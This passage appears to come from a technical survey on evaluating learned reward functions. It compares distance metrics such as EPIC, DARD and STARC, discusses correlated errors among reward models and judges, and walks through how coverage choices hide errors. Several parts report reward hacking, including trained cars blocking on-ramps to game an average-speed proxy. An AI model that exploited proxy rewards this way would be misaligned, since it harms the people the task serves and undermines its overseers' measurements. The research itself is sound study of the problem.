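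Noise in the reference can mislead an evaluator who tries to measure shared errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study panels of models that score answers. Researchers often estimate each judge's error by subtracting a stronger judge's score from its own. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in the stronger judge then appears in every judge's estimated error, where it looks exactly like a mistake the whole panel shares. This noise doesn't change how much the panel's judges disagree with each other.

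Their remedy is to add a second reference, measure a judge's error against each, and average the product of the two measurements. The references' noise cancels in this average if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges. For a single learned reward on the same scale, the average is then the reward's own mean squared error. Afrin and Shihab recommend references that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a held-out model, because two similar language models probably share errors, so the noise would not fully cancel.

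### Does agreement between learned rewards show that they are right?

Outside benchmarks, there may be no reference reward. For that case, Gleave and colleagues suggested computing the distances between many learned rewards and grouping those that are close together. They wrote that "larger clusters are more likely to be correct", since several methods had arrived at a similar result.

Agreement between learned rewards is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose three learned rewards each have a 20% chance of wrongly ranking the desk above the dishwasher. If their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong in about 1.5% of cases. If one common cause produces all the errors, they are wrong in 20% of the cases where they agree, and the second and third rewards add no evidence.

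The evaluator can't tell which case applies from the rewards alone. Afrin and Shihab prove this by taking any error that all the rewards share, adding it to the true reward, and subtracting it from each reward's error, which leaves every score unchanged. The evaluator therefore can't distinguish a cluster of correct rewards from a cluster of rewards that are all wrong in the same way without outside evidence or further assumptions.

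There is a good deal of evidence that reward models built from language models share errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then made five reward models from each using the same data. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data. But when one of them picked the best of several answers, reward models with the same pretraining seed rated its picks higher than those with other seeds did. Clusters would therefore form here only because of the random seed. Reward models with different seeds also shared some mistakes, and combining them reduced the exploitation of such errors without eliminating it.

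The starting model has a similar effect. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across the ten models, the choice of starting model accounted for over a quarter of the variance in how much their rankings of possible answers differed.

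Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preferences, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models narrowed only during the first third of training. Mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 preferences or more, and reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. If a survey happened to include more Llama-based models, the larger cluster would be the one that scores freedom higher.

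Adding more rewards to the average helps less when their errors are correlated. If J rewards have equally large errors with an average correlation of r, their mean is as accurate as the mean of J/(1 + (J − 1)r) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine model judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

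Choosing rewards from different model families may do little to reduce the errors they share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher error correlations between models with the same developer or architecture, but also between more accurate models, so the problem may grow as models improve. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairing across families on 15 open models from five families. When they read judgements from the models' internal activations with one kind of probe, it cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual error rates matter at least as much as the correlation, so a more accurate second model may help more than one from a different family.

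Clustering still has two sound uses, and both follow from the triangle inequality. First, it can reveal errors. Since D(A,B) ≤ D(A,R) + D(B,R), two rewards A and B that are 0.4 apart can't both be less than 0.2 from the true reward R. Second, although rewards that agree may all be wrong, if somebody carefully checks one member of a tight cluster against human judgement, the result carries over to the other members, give or take the small distance between them. Gleave and colleagues proposed something similar when they suggested studying one model's workings to get guarantees about its neighbours.

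### A hand-labelled reference for a kneeling robot

In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid using CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. The reward for each moment was the match between a picture of the robot and a phrase such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The simulator had no reward function for kneeling to compare CLIP's scores with, so they had to build their own reference.

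They took the training run in which the largest CLIP model had given the highest reward, collected behaviour from every saved checkpoint of that run, and pooled the images. One of the researchers then labelled each image 1 if the robot was kneeling and 0 if it was not. The written criteria required both knees on the floor and no loss of balance. Because this reward depends only on the state, removing shaping changes nothing except a constant, and the EPIC distance reduces to the plain correlation between CLIP's scores and the labels. That correlation is

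ρ = (spread of labels / spread of CLIP scores) × (mean CLIP score when kneeling − mean CLIP score otherwise)

where spread means standard deviation. The distance fell smoothly across four CLIP models of increasing size. Success at kneeling did not rise smoothly. In human ratings the robot succeeded in 0% of trials with each of the three smaller models and 100% with the largest.

This is a sensible way to get a reference with little effort, and the labels come from a person, not from CLIP. But the researchers give no estimate of ε, and they describe their human evaluation as very basic and possibly biased. A researcher from the team also judged the robot's success, using the same criteria as for the images. If those criteria are wrong about what counts as kneeling, the same error affects both the distances and the success rates, and the match between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

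The images also come from the policy of the largest model under test. That policy favored poses that the model scores highly, so the pool probably contains many of the model's successes and some of its mistakes. It may contain few of the poses that a smaller model would wrongly score highly. It's hard to say which way this biases the comparison.

Two-valued labels can also add distance for a good reward that gives partial credit for getting close. For example, if half the images show kneeling, a reward whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 could rank every kneeling image above every other image and still have a correlation of only 0.87 with the labels, which gives a distance of 0.26. These figures change with the share of kneeling images, so distances for different tasks are not comparable.

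Having a second person label some of the images would have given a rough estimate of ε. If half the images show kneeling and the labeller mislabels 5% of those and 5% of the rest, the labels correlate at 0.9 with the truth and ε is 0.22. In the worst case, the order of two CLIP models would then be certain only if their distances differed by at least 0.45. Random mistakes would do far less harm, because they lower every model's correlation by the same factor. A labeller who consistently accepts a deep crouch as kneeling is a bigger problem, because a CLIP model that makes the same mistake would get a better score.

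## Choosing a distance: which rewards count as the same

The score and the reference error ε both depend on which distance the evaluator uses, and most distances treat some different rewards as the same. A good learned reward gets a bad score if the distance counts harmless differences such as shaping, but a distance that treats too many rewards as the same misses differences that change what the robot does.

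### Why plain subtraction fails

The simplest candidate is L2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two rewards over all transitions. Skalse and colleagues give two arguments against it. First, a reward R and its multiple cR rank policies in the same order for any positive c, but the L2 distance between them is |c − 1| times the size of R, which grows without limit as c increases. Second, for a tiny positive δ, the rewards δR and −δR rank policies in opposite orders, but the distance between them is only 2δ times the size of R.

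Dividing each reward by its own size before subtracting solves both problems, but it doesn't remove the effect of shaping. A potential can be far larger than the reward itself, and the distance then mostly measures the potential.

### How EPIC removes shaping

EPIC deals with shaping first. It replaces each reward with a canonically shaped version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

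The evaluator draws S and S′ independently from one distribution over states and A from a distribution over actions, and E is the average over these draws. To see why shaping disappears, put the shaping term F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) through the formula on its own. With Φ̄ for the average potential, the four parts are:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| F(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γE[F(s′, A, S′)] | γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s′) |
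| −E[F(s, A, S′)] | −γΦ̄ + Φ(s) |
| −γE[F(S, A, S′)] | −γ²Φ̄ + γΦ̄ |

They add up to 0 for any potential. Nyanhongo and colleagues derive the constant that remains if S and S′ come from different distributions, but the next step of EPIC removes it. A wrong discount rate does more harm. If the shaping used γ and the evaluator uses γ′, the sum is (γ − γ′)(Φ(s′) − Φ̄), which varies from state to state and grows with the potential.

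Suppose the household robot now moves between the hall and the kitchen forever, through a door that sticks. In the hall, it can either wait there or push the door, which gets it into the kitchen half the time. From the kitchen, it always returns to the hall. It earns 4 when a push gets it into the kitchen and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.5 to keep the arithmetic simple. The shaped version uses Φ = 0 in the hall and Φ = 10 in the kitchen.

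| Transition | Reward | Shaped | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, push, still in hall | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Hall, push, kitchen | 4 | 9 | 2.75 |
| Hall, wait, still in hall | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Hall, wait, kitchen (impossible) | 0 | 5 | −1.25 |
| Kitchen to hall, either action | 0 | −10 | 0.25 |
| Kitchen to kitchen, either action (impossible) | 0 | −5 | −0.25 |

In the shaped column, with equal weight on both states and both actions, the average reward is 3.5 for leaving the hall, −7.5 for leaving the kitchen and −2 overall. The canonical value of the successful push is therefore 9 + 0.5 × (−7.5) − 3.5 − 0.5 × (−2) = 2.75. In the unshaped column, the averages are 1, 0 and 0.5, and the push has the same canonical value, 4 + 0 − 1 − 0.25 = 2.75.

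EPIC then takes the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards over the coverage distribution, the weighted set of transitions on which the evaluator compares them. Rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change the Pearson correlation, so this step removes differences in scale.

Gleave and colleagues illustrated the result on a three-by-three grid. The rewards Sparse and Dense look different, but Dense is a rescaled and shaped copy of Sparse, and the EPIC distance between them is 0. Two other rewards, Path and Cliff, are 0.27 apart even though they have the same optimal policy when the robot always moves in the chosen direction. If the robot sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour along the top row, which incurs a penalty of 1 but avoids the risk of falling into a square with a penalty of 4. An evaluator who trained policies only on the non-slippery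 grid could conclude that Path and Cliff were equivalent.

### Two simpler distances

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two baselines of their own. *Episode return correlation* (ERC) adds up each reward over whole episodes and takes the Pearson distance between the totals. This seems natural because a policy maximises the total, and because shaping adds only a constant to each total if every episode starts and ends in the same states.

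When the starting state varies, shaping no longer adds the same amount to every episode's total. Suppose the robot sometimes starts in the hall and sometimes in the study. If both rewards have a huge potential in the study, the starting room determines almost all of the total, and even unrelated rewards look nearly identical. If the potential is hugely positive in one reward and hugely negative in the other, two rewards that differ only in their shaping look like opposites.

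The other baseline, *nearest point in equivalence class* (NPEC), searches all scaled and shaped versions of one reward for the one closest to the other reward. Scaling any reward down brings it close to zero, so adjusting both rewards would always give a distance of 0. NPEC therefore adjusts only one reward, and divides the result by the distance that an all-zero reward would get. The distance from A to B can then differ from the distance from B to A, and the triangle inequality, which the ε bound relies on, may not hold.

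NPEC is also hard to compute. Outside small environments, the search uses gradient descent, which may stop before it finds the nearest version. Stopping early makes both the numerator and the denominator too large, so the ratio can be too high or too low.

Both baselines failed on a very simple task, in which a point accelerates along a line towards the origin. For a pair of equivalent rewards, ERC gave 0.56 and NPEC gave 0.58, while EPIC gave less than 0.001. Computing the NPEC distances for the task took 31 hours. EPIC took under two hours, or 17 seconds at lower precision.

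### Learned rewards and impossible transitions

EPIC's averages pair every state with every other state, including pairs that no robot could move between. This does no harm when both rewards are short programs whose author thought about every case. But when a reward is a neural network trained only on real movements, its output for an impossible one, such as a robot jumping across a room, is more or less arbitrary.

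Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called DARD to avoid this. It uses a transition model, which predicts where each action leads, and replaces the canonical form with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state that the robot could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. Potentials cancel as before, and the last step is again to compute the Pearson distance. Only the last term can still involve impossible moves, because S″ may not be reachable from S′, but these moves stay near the original transition.

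In one of the DARD paper's tests, an agent steers around bouncing balls. One hand-written reward matched a shaped copy of the reference on every possible transition and returned random noise on impossible ones. Its distance from the reference was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. A network fitted directly to reward values was 0.69 from the reference under EPIC and 0.03 under DARD, and agents trained on it did at least as well as agents trained on the reference.

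In a test with a simulated robot arm, EPIC ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order. It gave a distance of 0.165 for a reward learned from comparisons and 0.182 for one fitted to reward values, but arms trained on them earned about 33 and 82, respectively. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 and 0.050.

DARD works poorly when every available action leads to almost the same reward. It compares each transition with its neighbours, so what remains after the subtraction is mostly noise. This happens in robotics when time steps are short and the reward changes smoothly. Partly for this reason, Wulfe and colleagues lengthened the time step in the arm task from 2 simulator steps to 5.

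### Rewards that differ only by luck

Suppose we change the door reward to give 2 for every push, whether or not the door opens. The old version gave 4 half the time, so the average reward for pushing is the same, and in this house the two versions rank all policies identically. Changes like this, which keep the average reward for each state and action the same, are called *S′-redistribution*. EPIC and DARD don't remove them.

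STARC does. The name covers a family of distances, all of which have three steps. The evaluator converts each reward to a canonical form that removes both shaping and S′-redistribution, divides it by its size, and measures the distance between the results. The canonical form that Skalse and colleagues recommend for practical use is *value-adjusted levelling* (VAL):

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)]

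S′ is now the next state that the environment actually produces after action a in state s, and V^π(s) is the average discounted return from s under a fixed policy π. The formula gives the action's advantage, which is how much more return the robot gets by taking that action once and then following π than by following π from the start. Any π works, even one that performs badly. Shaping lowers V^π(s) by Φ(s), which cancels the potential, and averaging over S′ removes the redistribution.

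For the sticky door, let π be the policy that always waits. Under the original reward, this policy earns nothing, so V is 0 in both rooms. A push in the hall has an average reward of 2, so its canonical value is 2. Every other action has a canonical value of 0.

Under the shaped reward, V is 0 in the hall and −10 in the kitchen. A push has an average reward of 4.5 and leads to an average value of −5, which gives 4.5 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2. In the kitchen, the result is −10 + 10 + 0 = 0. The reward that gives 2 for every push also comes out as 2 for pushing and 0 for everything else. The STARC distance between any two of the three rewards is therefore 0.

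EPIC does not. The canonical form of the reward for every push matches the one in the table except in the top two rows, which become 1.25 and 0.75. Across the eight transitions (the kitchen rows count twice), the products of the two canonical rewards sum to 3.5, and their respective squares sum to 10.5 and 4.5. The correlation is 3.5/√(10.5 × 4.5) ≈ 0.51, and the EPIC distance is about 0.50. The DARD distance is roughly 0.55 if the evaluator samples each state and action equally often and the door determines the outcome.

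Skalse and colleagues tested how much this matters in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They computed 223 distance measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards and checked how well each one correlated with regret. With L2 norms, the correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for VAL. Eight of the ten best measures used VAL.

The choice of norm can matter even more than the canonical form. Switching VAL from L2 to L1, which sums absolute values instead of squares, raised its correlation to 0.873. One combination of norms based on the largest single entry lowered the correlation for EPIC's canonical form to 0.052. The random environments had random transitions, so S′-redistribution could have a large effect. In a deterministic environment, each action has only one possible outcome, so S′-redistribution can change only the rewards on impossible transitions.

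### Objections to EPIC and DARD

Skalse and colleagues proved that EPIC can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank policies identically under all dynamics. So although EPIC has to work under any dynamics, its distance of 0.50 between the two door rewards doesn't show that they would rank policies differently under other dynamics. The example in the proof resembles the door. One reward gives 1 if an action leads to one place and a tiny positive amount if it leads to another, and the other reward swaps the two values. Wherever the action leads, taking it more often scores higher under both rewards.

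The EPIC distance can also be close to zero for two rewards that disagree completely about policies. Suppose the door reward also gives 1,000 for waiting in the hall and ending up in the kitchen, which never happens. A second reward is identical except that it gives −4 instead of 4 for entering the kitchen. The robot never receives the 1,000, so the two rewards rank every pair of policies in opposite orders, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.003. Excluding impossible transitions from the coverage distribution still leaves the distance below 0.01, because the canonical form has already averaged in the 1,000. Skalse and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for any transition function, so a small EPIC distance does not limit regret as a share of the reward at stake.

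They object to DARD partly because they could not establish whether a reward and its canonical form always rank policies in the same order. This is unclear because DARD's canonical form isn't generally a shaped version of the original reward. Its last term depends on s and s′ together in a way that no potential can. Applying the conversion twice can also give a different result from applying it once.

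They also give an example in which DARD fails. Three states follow one another in a loop regardless of what the agent does, so all policies are equally good. Two rewards are 0 on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones, but DARD still assigns them a positive distance.

### Should a distance depend on the dynamics?

The main argument for a distance that doesn't depend on the dynamics is that the robot may be deployed where the dynamics are different. The reward for entering the kitchen and the reward for pushing are interchangeable only while the door works. If somebody locks the door, the reward for entering gives the robot no reason to do anything, while the reward for pushing still gives it a reason to push the locked door forever. The STARC distance, measured before the door was locked, is 0 and doesn't reflect this difference, while the EPIC distance of 0.50 does.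 Gleave and colleagues deliberately included impossible transitions because they may become possible in deployment.

Skalse and colleagues reply that an evaluator who cares about another environment can compute STARC there. VAL needs only samples of what happens after each action, not a written model of the dynamics. But this doesn't help an evaluator who doesn't know where the robot will be used. Skalse and colleagues also describe similar distances that don't use the dynamics, but these have weaker guarantees.

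EPIC's protection against a change of environment depends on how reliable the reward values are on transitions that nobody has seen. EPIC is a reasonable choice for comparing two hand-written rewards when the deployment environment is uncertain. STARC or DARD makes more sense for a neural network reward in a simulator that won't change, because the impossible transitions that EPIC includes add mostly noise.

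| Distance | Treats as the same | Discount rate | Dynamics | Policies it is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Nothing except identical rewards | Not used | Not used | None |
| ERC | Rewards whose episode totals correlate perfectly | Used in the totals | Enter through the sampled episodes | Whichever policies produced the episodes |
| NPEC | Scaled and shaped versions | Known and fixed | Not used | Optimal policies under any dynamics |
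| EPIC | Scaled and shaped versions | Known and fixed | Not used | Optimal policies under any dynamics |
| DARD | Scaled and shaped versions | Known and fixed | Known or learned, and unchanged in use | Optimal policies in one environment |
| STARC | Scaled, shaped and redistributed versions | Known and fixed | Samples are enough, but results hold for one environment | All policies in one environment |

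None of these distances treats two rewards as the same just because they have the same best policy. The learned reward that gave −1,000 for leaving the cup on the desk never made the robot act wrongly, but it would still score poorly. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is strict and suggest that a weaker one might allow more lenient distances.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that when episodes are finite, shaping is safe only if every terminal state has a potential of zero. Suppose that in the original cup task, the terminal state with the cup on the floor has a potential of 20. The reward for putting the cup there then rises by 0.9 × 20 = 18, from 1 to 19, and the robot prefers the floor to the dishwasher. EPIC still gives a distance of 0, because its formula doesn't treat terminal states differently.

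### When the estimate is wrong even though the reference is right

In small environments a computer can calculate these distances exactly. In larger ones it has to estimate them from samples, and the estimate can be badly wrong even when the evaluator knows the true reward.

Missing transitions are one source of error for EPIC. Nyanhongo and colleagues took a constant reward of 1 in an environment with eight states, shaped it with random potentials, and computed the canonical value of a single transition 1,000 times. The correct answer is always 0. With every transition available, EPIC's estimate had a standard deviation of 0. With about a third of the transitions missing it was 2.84, and with about 77% missing it was 7.36, more than seven times the unshaped reward. The potentials no longer cancelled because the formula divided its sums by the full number of transitions instead of the number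 available.

Their alternative, SRRD, takes most of its averages over transitions that follow one another in the data, then adds four more terms to cancel the potentials left over. Two of its eight terms can still require transitions that are missing from the data. It was more stable than EPIC in the same test, but it takes more computation because it averages over pairs of samples for every transition it scores.

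STARC needs a value function for each reward. In a large environment, the evaluator has to train a neural network to estimate these functions. Nyanhongo and colleagues consider this somewhat self-defeating, since comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid training, and evaluating a policy can take about as much computation as learning one. Errors in the network's estimates also make the distance less accurate.

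Skalse and colleagues tested STARC on Reacher, a simulated arm that reaches for a target. With L2 norms, distances run from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for opposite ones, and unrelated rewards are about 1.41 apart. (The version used for the misspecification results runs from 0 to 1.) A shaped copy of the reference should have scored 0 but scored 0.90. A reward with a second, less important target scored 1.26, and a random reward scored 1.38. The reference with its sign flipped scored 1.71 instead of 2.

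The researchers suggest that the method adds up absolute values, so errors accumulate instead of cancelling. For two canonical rewards of length 1, a distance d corresponds to a correlation of 1 − d²/2. Noise moved both implied correlations towards zero. The shaped copy's distance of 0.90 implies a correlation of about 0.60 instead of the true 1, and the flipped reward's distance of 1.71 implies about −0.46 instead of the true −1.

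The order of the four rewards was still right, and Skalse and colleagues argue that this is enough for ranking. That holds only if the noise is similar for every reward. Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (2026), found cases where the noise apparently differs. They were testing a rival measure that needs no reference reward, but they gave STARC the exact reference. The two tasks were DoorKey, where an agent in a grid finds a key, opens a door and reaches a goal, and HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal runs. The table shows the STARC distances they reported, with DoorKey averaged over ten versions of the task.

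| Reward | DoorKey | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| The reference itself | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped copy of the reference | 1.32 | 0.67 |
| Reference plus a small bonus for a second goal | 1.66 | 0.25 |
| Reference plus a large bonus for a second goal | 1.73 | 0.81 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | 1.60 | 1.89 |

In HalfCheetah, the equivalent reward was more than twice as far from the reference as the reward with a small unwanted bonus. An evaluator who trusted these distances would choose the wrong reward. In DoorKey, a constant reward, which contains no information about the key or the goal, scored slightly better than the reference plus a small bonus.

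The HalfCheetah result probably occurs because shaping adds large terms that the value network cancels imperfectly, while a small bonus adds little that needs cancelling. If so, the estimate partly measures how heavily a reward is shaped. In DoorKey, some of the shaped copy's distance could also be real if the potential was not zero at the goal.

An evaluator can measure this noise before scoring any learned reward by shaping the reference with several potentials of different sizes, flipping its sign, and running the whole estimation on each copy. The shaped copies should score 0, so their actual scores show how far apart two rewards must be before the difference is meaningful. In HalfCheetah, this check would have given at least 0.67, enough to reject the ranking of the small bonus.

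## Choosing the transitions on which rewards are compared

The evaluator also has to choose the coverage distribution, which determines how much each transition counts. If a state has no weight in this distribution or in the averages that remove shaping, errors in its reward don't affect the distance. But a policy in training moves towards states where the learned reward is too high, including states that rarely appear in the evaluator's data.

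### How little a rare error counts

Suppose the reward depends only on where the household robot leaves the cup, so that EPIC reduces to a plain correlation. The learned reward is right about every place except the cooker, which it overrates by h standard deviations of the true reward. Let w be the cooker's weight in the coverage distribution, and suppose its true reward is average. Measured in units of the true reward's variance, the error adds h²w(1 − w) to the variance of the learned reward and nothing to the covariance, so

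ρ = 1/√(1 + h²w(1 − w))

When w is very small, the distance is about h√w/2. With h = 10, the distance is 0.38 if 1% of the data involve the cooker, 0.05 if one case in 10,000 does, and 0.005 if one in a million does. As long as the learned reward rates no other place as highly as the cooker, the trained robot always leaves the cup there, so the regret is the same in all three cases.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found this kind of failure in several simulators. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that some base policy visits. Where that policy rarely goes, the two rewards can differ by any amount. (*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adopts the same definition.)

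In one traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The true reward was minus the total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. The two correlated under ordinary driving, but cars trained on average speed blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic move freely while everyone on the ramps waited. Their true reward was −57,380, against −2,280 for the base policy. Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely, so an evaluator with data from normal driving would probably have missed the problem.

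In all five of their test settings, training on the proxy alone produced a policy with less true reward than the base policy. When they penalised the cars for reaching states and actions that were rare under the base policy, the true reward rose to −1,150. Computing a distance on data from a base policy is therefore more reasonable if training will include such a penalty.

Measures that compare whole trajectories also depend on coverage. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose one partly because it tests how a reward ranks all trajectories, not just the highest-scoring ones, but they call it a strong measure only for a "sufficiently large and diverse" set of trajectories.

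### The Mirage experiment

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make their own distance metric fail. In their maze, a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage assigns too high a reward at only one spot, which is far from the start, on the other side of the wall.

They measured distances on data from three policies: one that moved at random, an expert trained on the maze's reward, and a mixture that followed one of these two and had a 5% chance of switching to the other at each step. They also trained nine policies on each reward and recorded their average true reward.

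| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maze's own reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.19 |
| Network fitted to reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On random movement, Mirage scored better than a learned reward that trained policies almost as well as the true reward did, because random movement rarely reaches the mirage. On the expert's routes, Mirage scored the same as the true reward, because the expert goes straight to the goal and never comes near the mirage. The mixture of the two often follows the expert's route around the wall and then moves randomly, so it passes the mirage often enough for the error to affect the score.

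On the random data, the wide 95% interval for Mirage's distance was a warning sign. It ran from 0.0035 to 0.0352, while the interval for the fitted network ran only from 0.0355 to 0.0361. The estimate for Mirage probably depended on how many visits to the mirage each sample included. If samples from the same policy give very different distances, the evaluator should look for a large error in a rarely visited place.

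The mixture worked here because its transitions happened to include the mirage. It would still have missed an error in a region that neither policy approaches. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that any method that treats a reward as a black box, including training a policy on it, predicts the reward's behavior only on the transitions the method visits.

### Deliberately bad distributions

EPIC was fairly robust to the choice among these three policies, except on Mirage. The four learned rewards kept the same order, and each one's distance varied by less than a factor of two. NPEC and ERC were less stable. On random data, the better AIRL reward was 96 times as far from the true reward under NPEC as the reward learned from comparisons, but on expert data it was only twice as far. Under ERC, the ratio fell from 22 to about 1.5.

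Gleave and colleagues then tried four distributions that nobody should use:

- *Shuffled*: states, actions and next states from random movement, drawn independently of each other, so that most transitions are impossible.
- *Noise*: states and next states made of random numbers.
- *Jail*: random movement confined to a square 0.09 units wide, about 0.5 units from the goal.
- *Wrong corner*: a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal.

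| Reward | Random movement | Shuffled | Noise | Jail | Wrong corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reward values | 0.036 | 0.128 | 0.398 | 0.705 | 0.206 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.147 | 0.433 | 0.463 | 0.349 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.573 | 0.541 | 0.713 | 0.710 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.628 | 0.558 | 0.669 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.042 | 0.00006 | 0.00003 | 0.00005 |

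The impossible transitions left the order of the learned rewards unchanged but made them harder to tell apart. The worst learned reward was about 22 times as far from the true reward as the best on random movement, but only 1.6 times as far with noise.

The jail distorted the ranking more. The best reward dropped to third place, behind one of the AIRL rewards. The true reward probably varies very little inside such a small square, so the correlation there mostly reflects small errors in the networks. Transitions from the policy that heads for the wrong corner also swapped the order of the two AIRL rewards. EPIC's ranking therefore changed in two of the four distributions by Gleave and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it changed in only one. Mirage had the smallest distance in all four.

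They recommend broad coverage of *plausible* transitions. This also makes the step that removes shaping more stable. If the reward for one transition, from state x by action u to state x′, is wrong by λ, the correction that EPIC adds to any reward changes by at most

λ(1 + γD(x)) · P(u) · D(x′)

where D is the weight of each state in the averages and P the weight of each action. With γ = 0.99, 100 equally likely states and four equally likely actions, an error of 1 changes the correction by at most 0.0025. With only two equally likely states and one action, it can change it by 0.75.

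### Asking a network about transitions it never saw

Broader coverage makes the evaluator test a learned reward more often on transitions that were not in its training data. Wulfe and colleagues tested how much this matters in their bouncing-balls and robot-arm tasks. They collected data with a random policy and with an expert, and used separate sets to train the rewards, check them and measure the distances. They then trained a policy on each reward and recorded the policy's true return. They ran the full experiment five times.

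Their most informative comparison is between two networks that they fitted to reward values in the same way, one on real transitions and the other on shuffled ones. In the shuffled transitions, the action and next state came from elsewhere in the data, as they do in EPIC's averages.

| Task and training data | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | DARD, random | DARD, expert | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
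| Balls, real | 0.690 | 0.613 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 12.0 |
| Balls, shuffled | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 11.9 |
| Arm, real | 0.182 | 0.175 | 0.050 | 0.184 | 82.3 |
| Arm, shuffled | 0.027 | 0.061 | 0.031 | 0.130 | 80.4 |

In the balls task, the two networks trained equally good policies, but on random data their EPIC distances differed by a factor of almost 50. The distance was still 0.613 on the expert's data, so narrower coverage didn't solve the problem. EPIC's averages include impossible transitions even when the data come from a single careful policy.

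The balls result probably overstates the usual effect, because Wulfe and colleagues deliberately gave that network inputs, such as the squared distance between a ball's old and new positions, that go wrong on impossible transitions. The effect was smaller for the arm, whose network received only the plain state, action and next state, though EPIC ranked the two learned arm rewards wrongly on expert data too.

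EPIC worked so well in the maze because the maze's reward doesn't depend on the next state. The networks learned to mostly ignore the next state, so impossible next states did little harm. When Wulfe and colleagues fitted their own network to the maze's reward, its EPIC distance on random data was 0.015 and its DARD distance was 0.195. Lengthening the time steps fivefold reduced the DARD distance to 0.016.

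DARD also depends on the coverage distribution. The arm network trained on real transitions scored 0.050 on random data and 0.184 on expert data, although the order of the rewards stayed the same. Wulfe and colleagues also compared 128 arm rewards with random weights on reaching the target, staying close to it and avoiding large movements. On random data, some rewards with almost no penalty for large movements had a large distance but trained good policies. A random policy makes large movements constantly, while the trained arm made them only for the first few steps and then stayed almost still, so the random data greatly exaggerated the effect of the missing penalty.

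A learned transition model can also hide an error. In driving data, collisions are so rare that the model may never predict one. DARD might then treat two rewards that differ only on collisions as the same, unless the evaluation data include collisions.

### Transitions that become possible later

Gleave and colleagues argue that impossible transitions can still matter after deployment. For example, the household robot can't get from the hall to the study in one step by itself, but somebody could carry it there. If the learned reward gives an arbitrary 50 for that move, the robot may learn to get in people's way so that they carry it. A large EPIC distance would then be a correct warning.

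Wulfe and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that someone who does not know the dynamics could justifiably call two rewards different even if the rewards differ only on impossible transitions.

EPIC includes every conceivable transition, but a real change of environment makes only a few of them possible. It seems better to simulate changes that might happen, such as a moved wall or people carrying the robot, and add the resulting transitions to the coverage distribution. This also keeps the distribution closer to the transitions that policies will produce, which tightens the regret bound that Gleave and colleagues proved.

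The argument for comparing rewards on impossible transitions is even weaker when the reference is also a fitted network. Wulfe and colleagues suggest building such a reference from a small set of demonstrations with hand-labelled rewards. Those labels don't cover impossible transitions, such as a robot jumping across a room, so the reference's values for them are as arbitrary as the learned reward's.

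Suppose these arbitrary values add noise with half the variance of the real reward. If only the learned reward has this noise, an otherwise perfect reward gets a distance of 0.30. If the reference also has independent noise of the same size, the distance rises to 0.41. Anyone who publishes a fitted reference should therefore also publish the transitions it was fitted to, so that users know where its values are meaningful.

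### A procedure for choosing and checking the coverage

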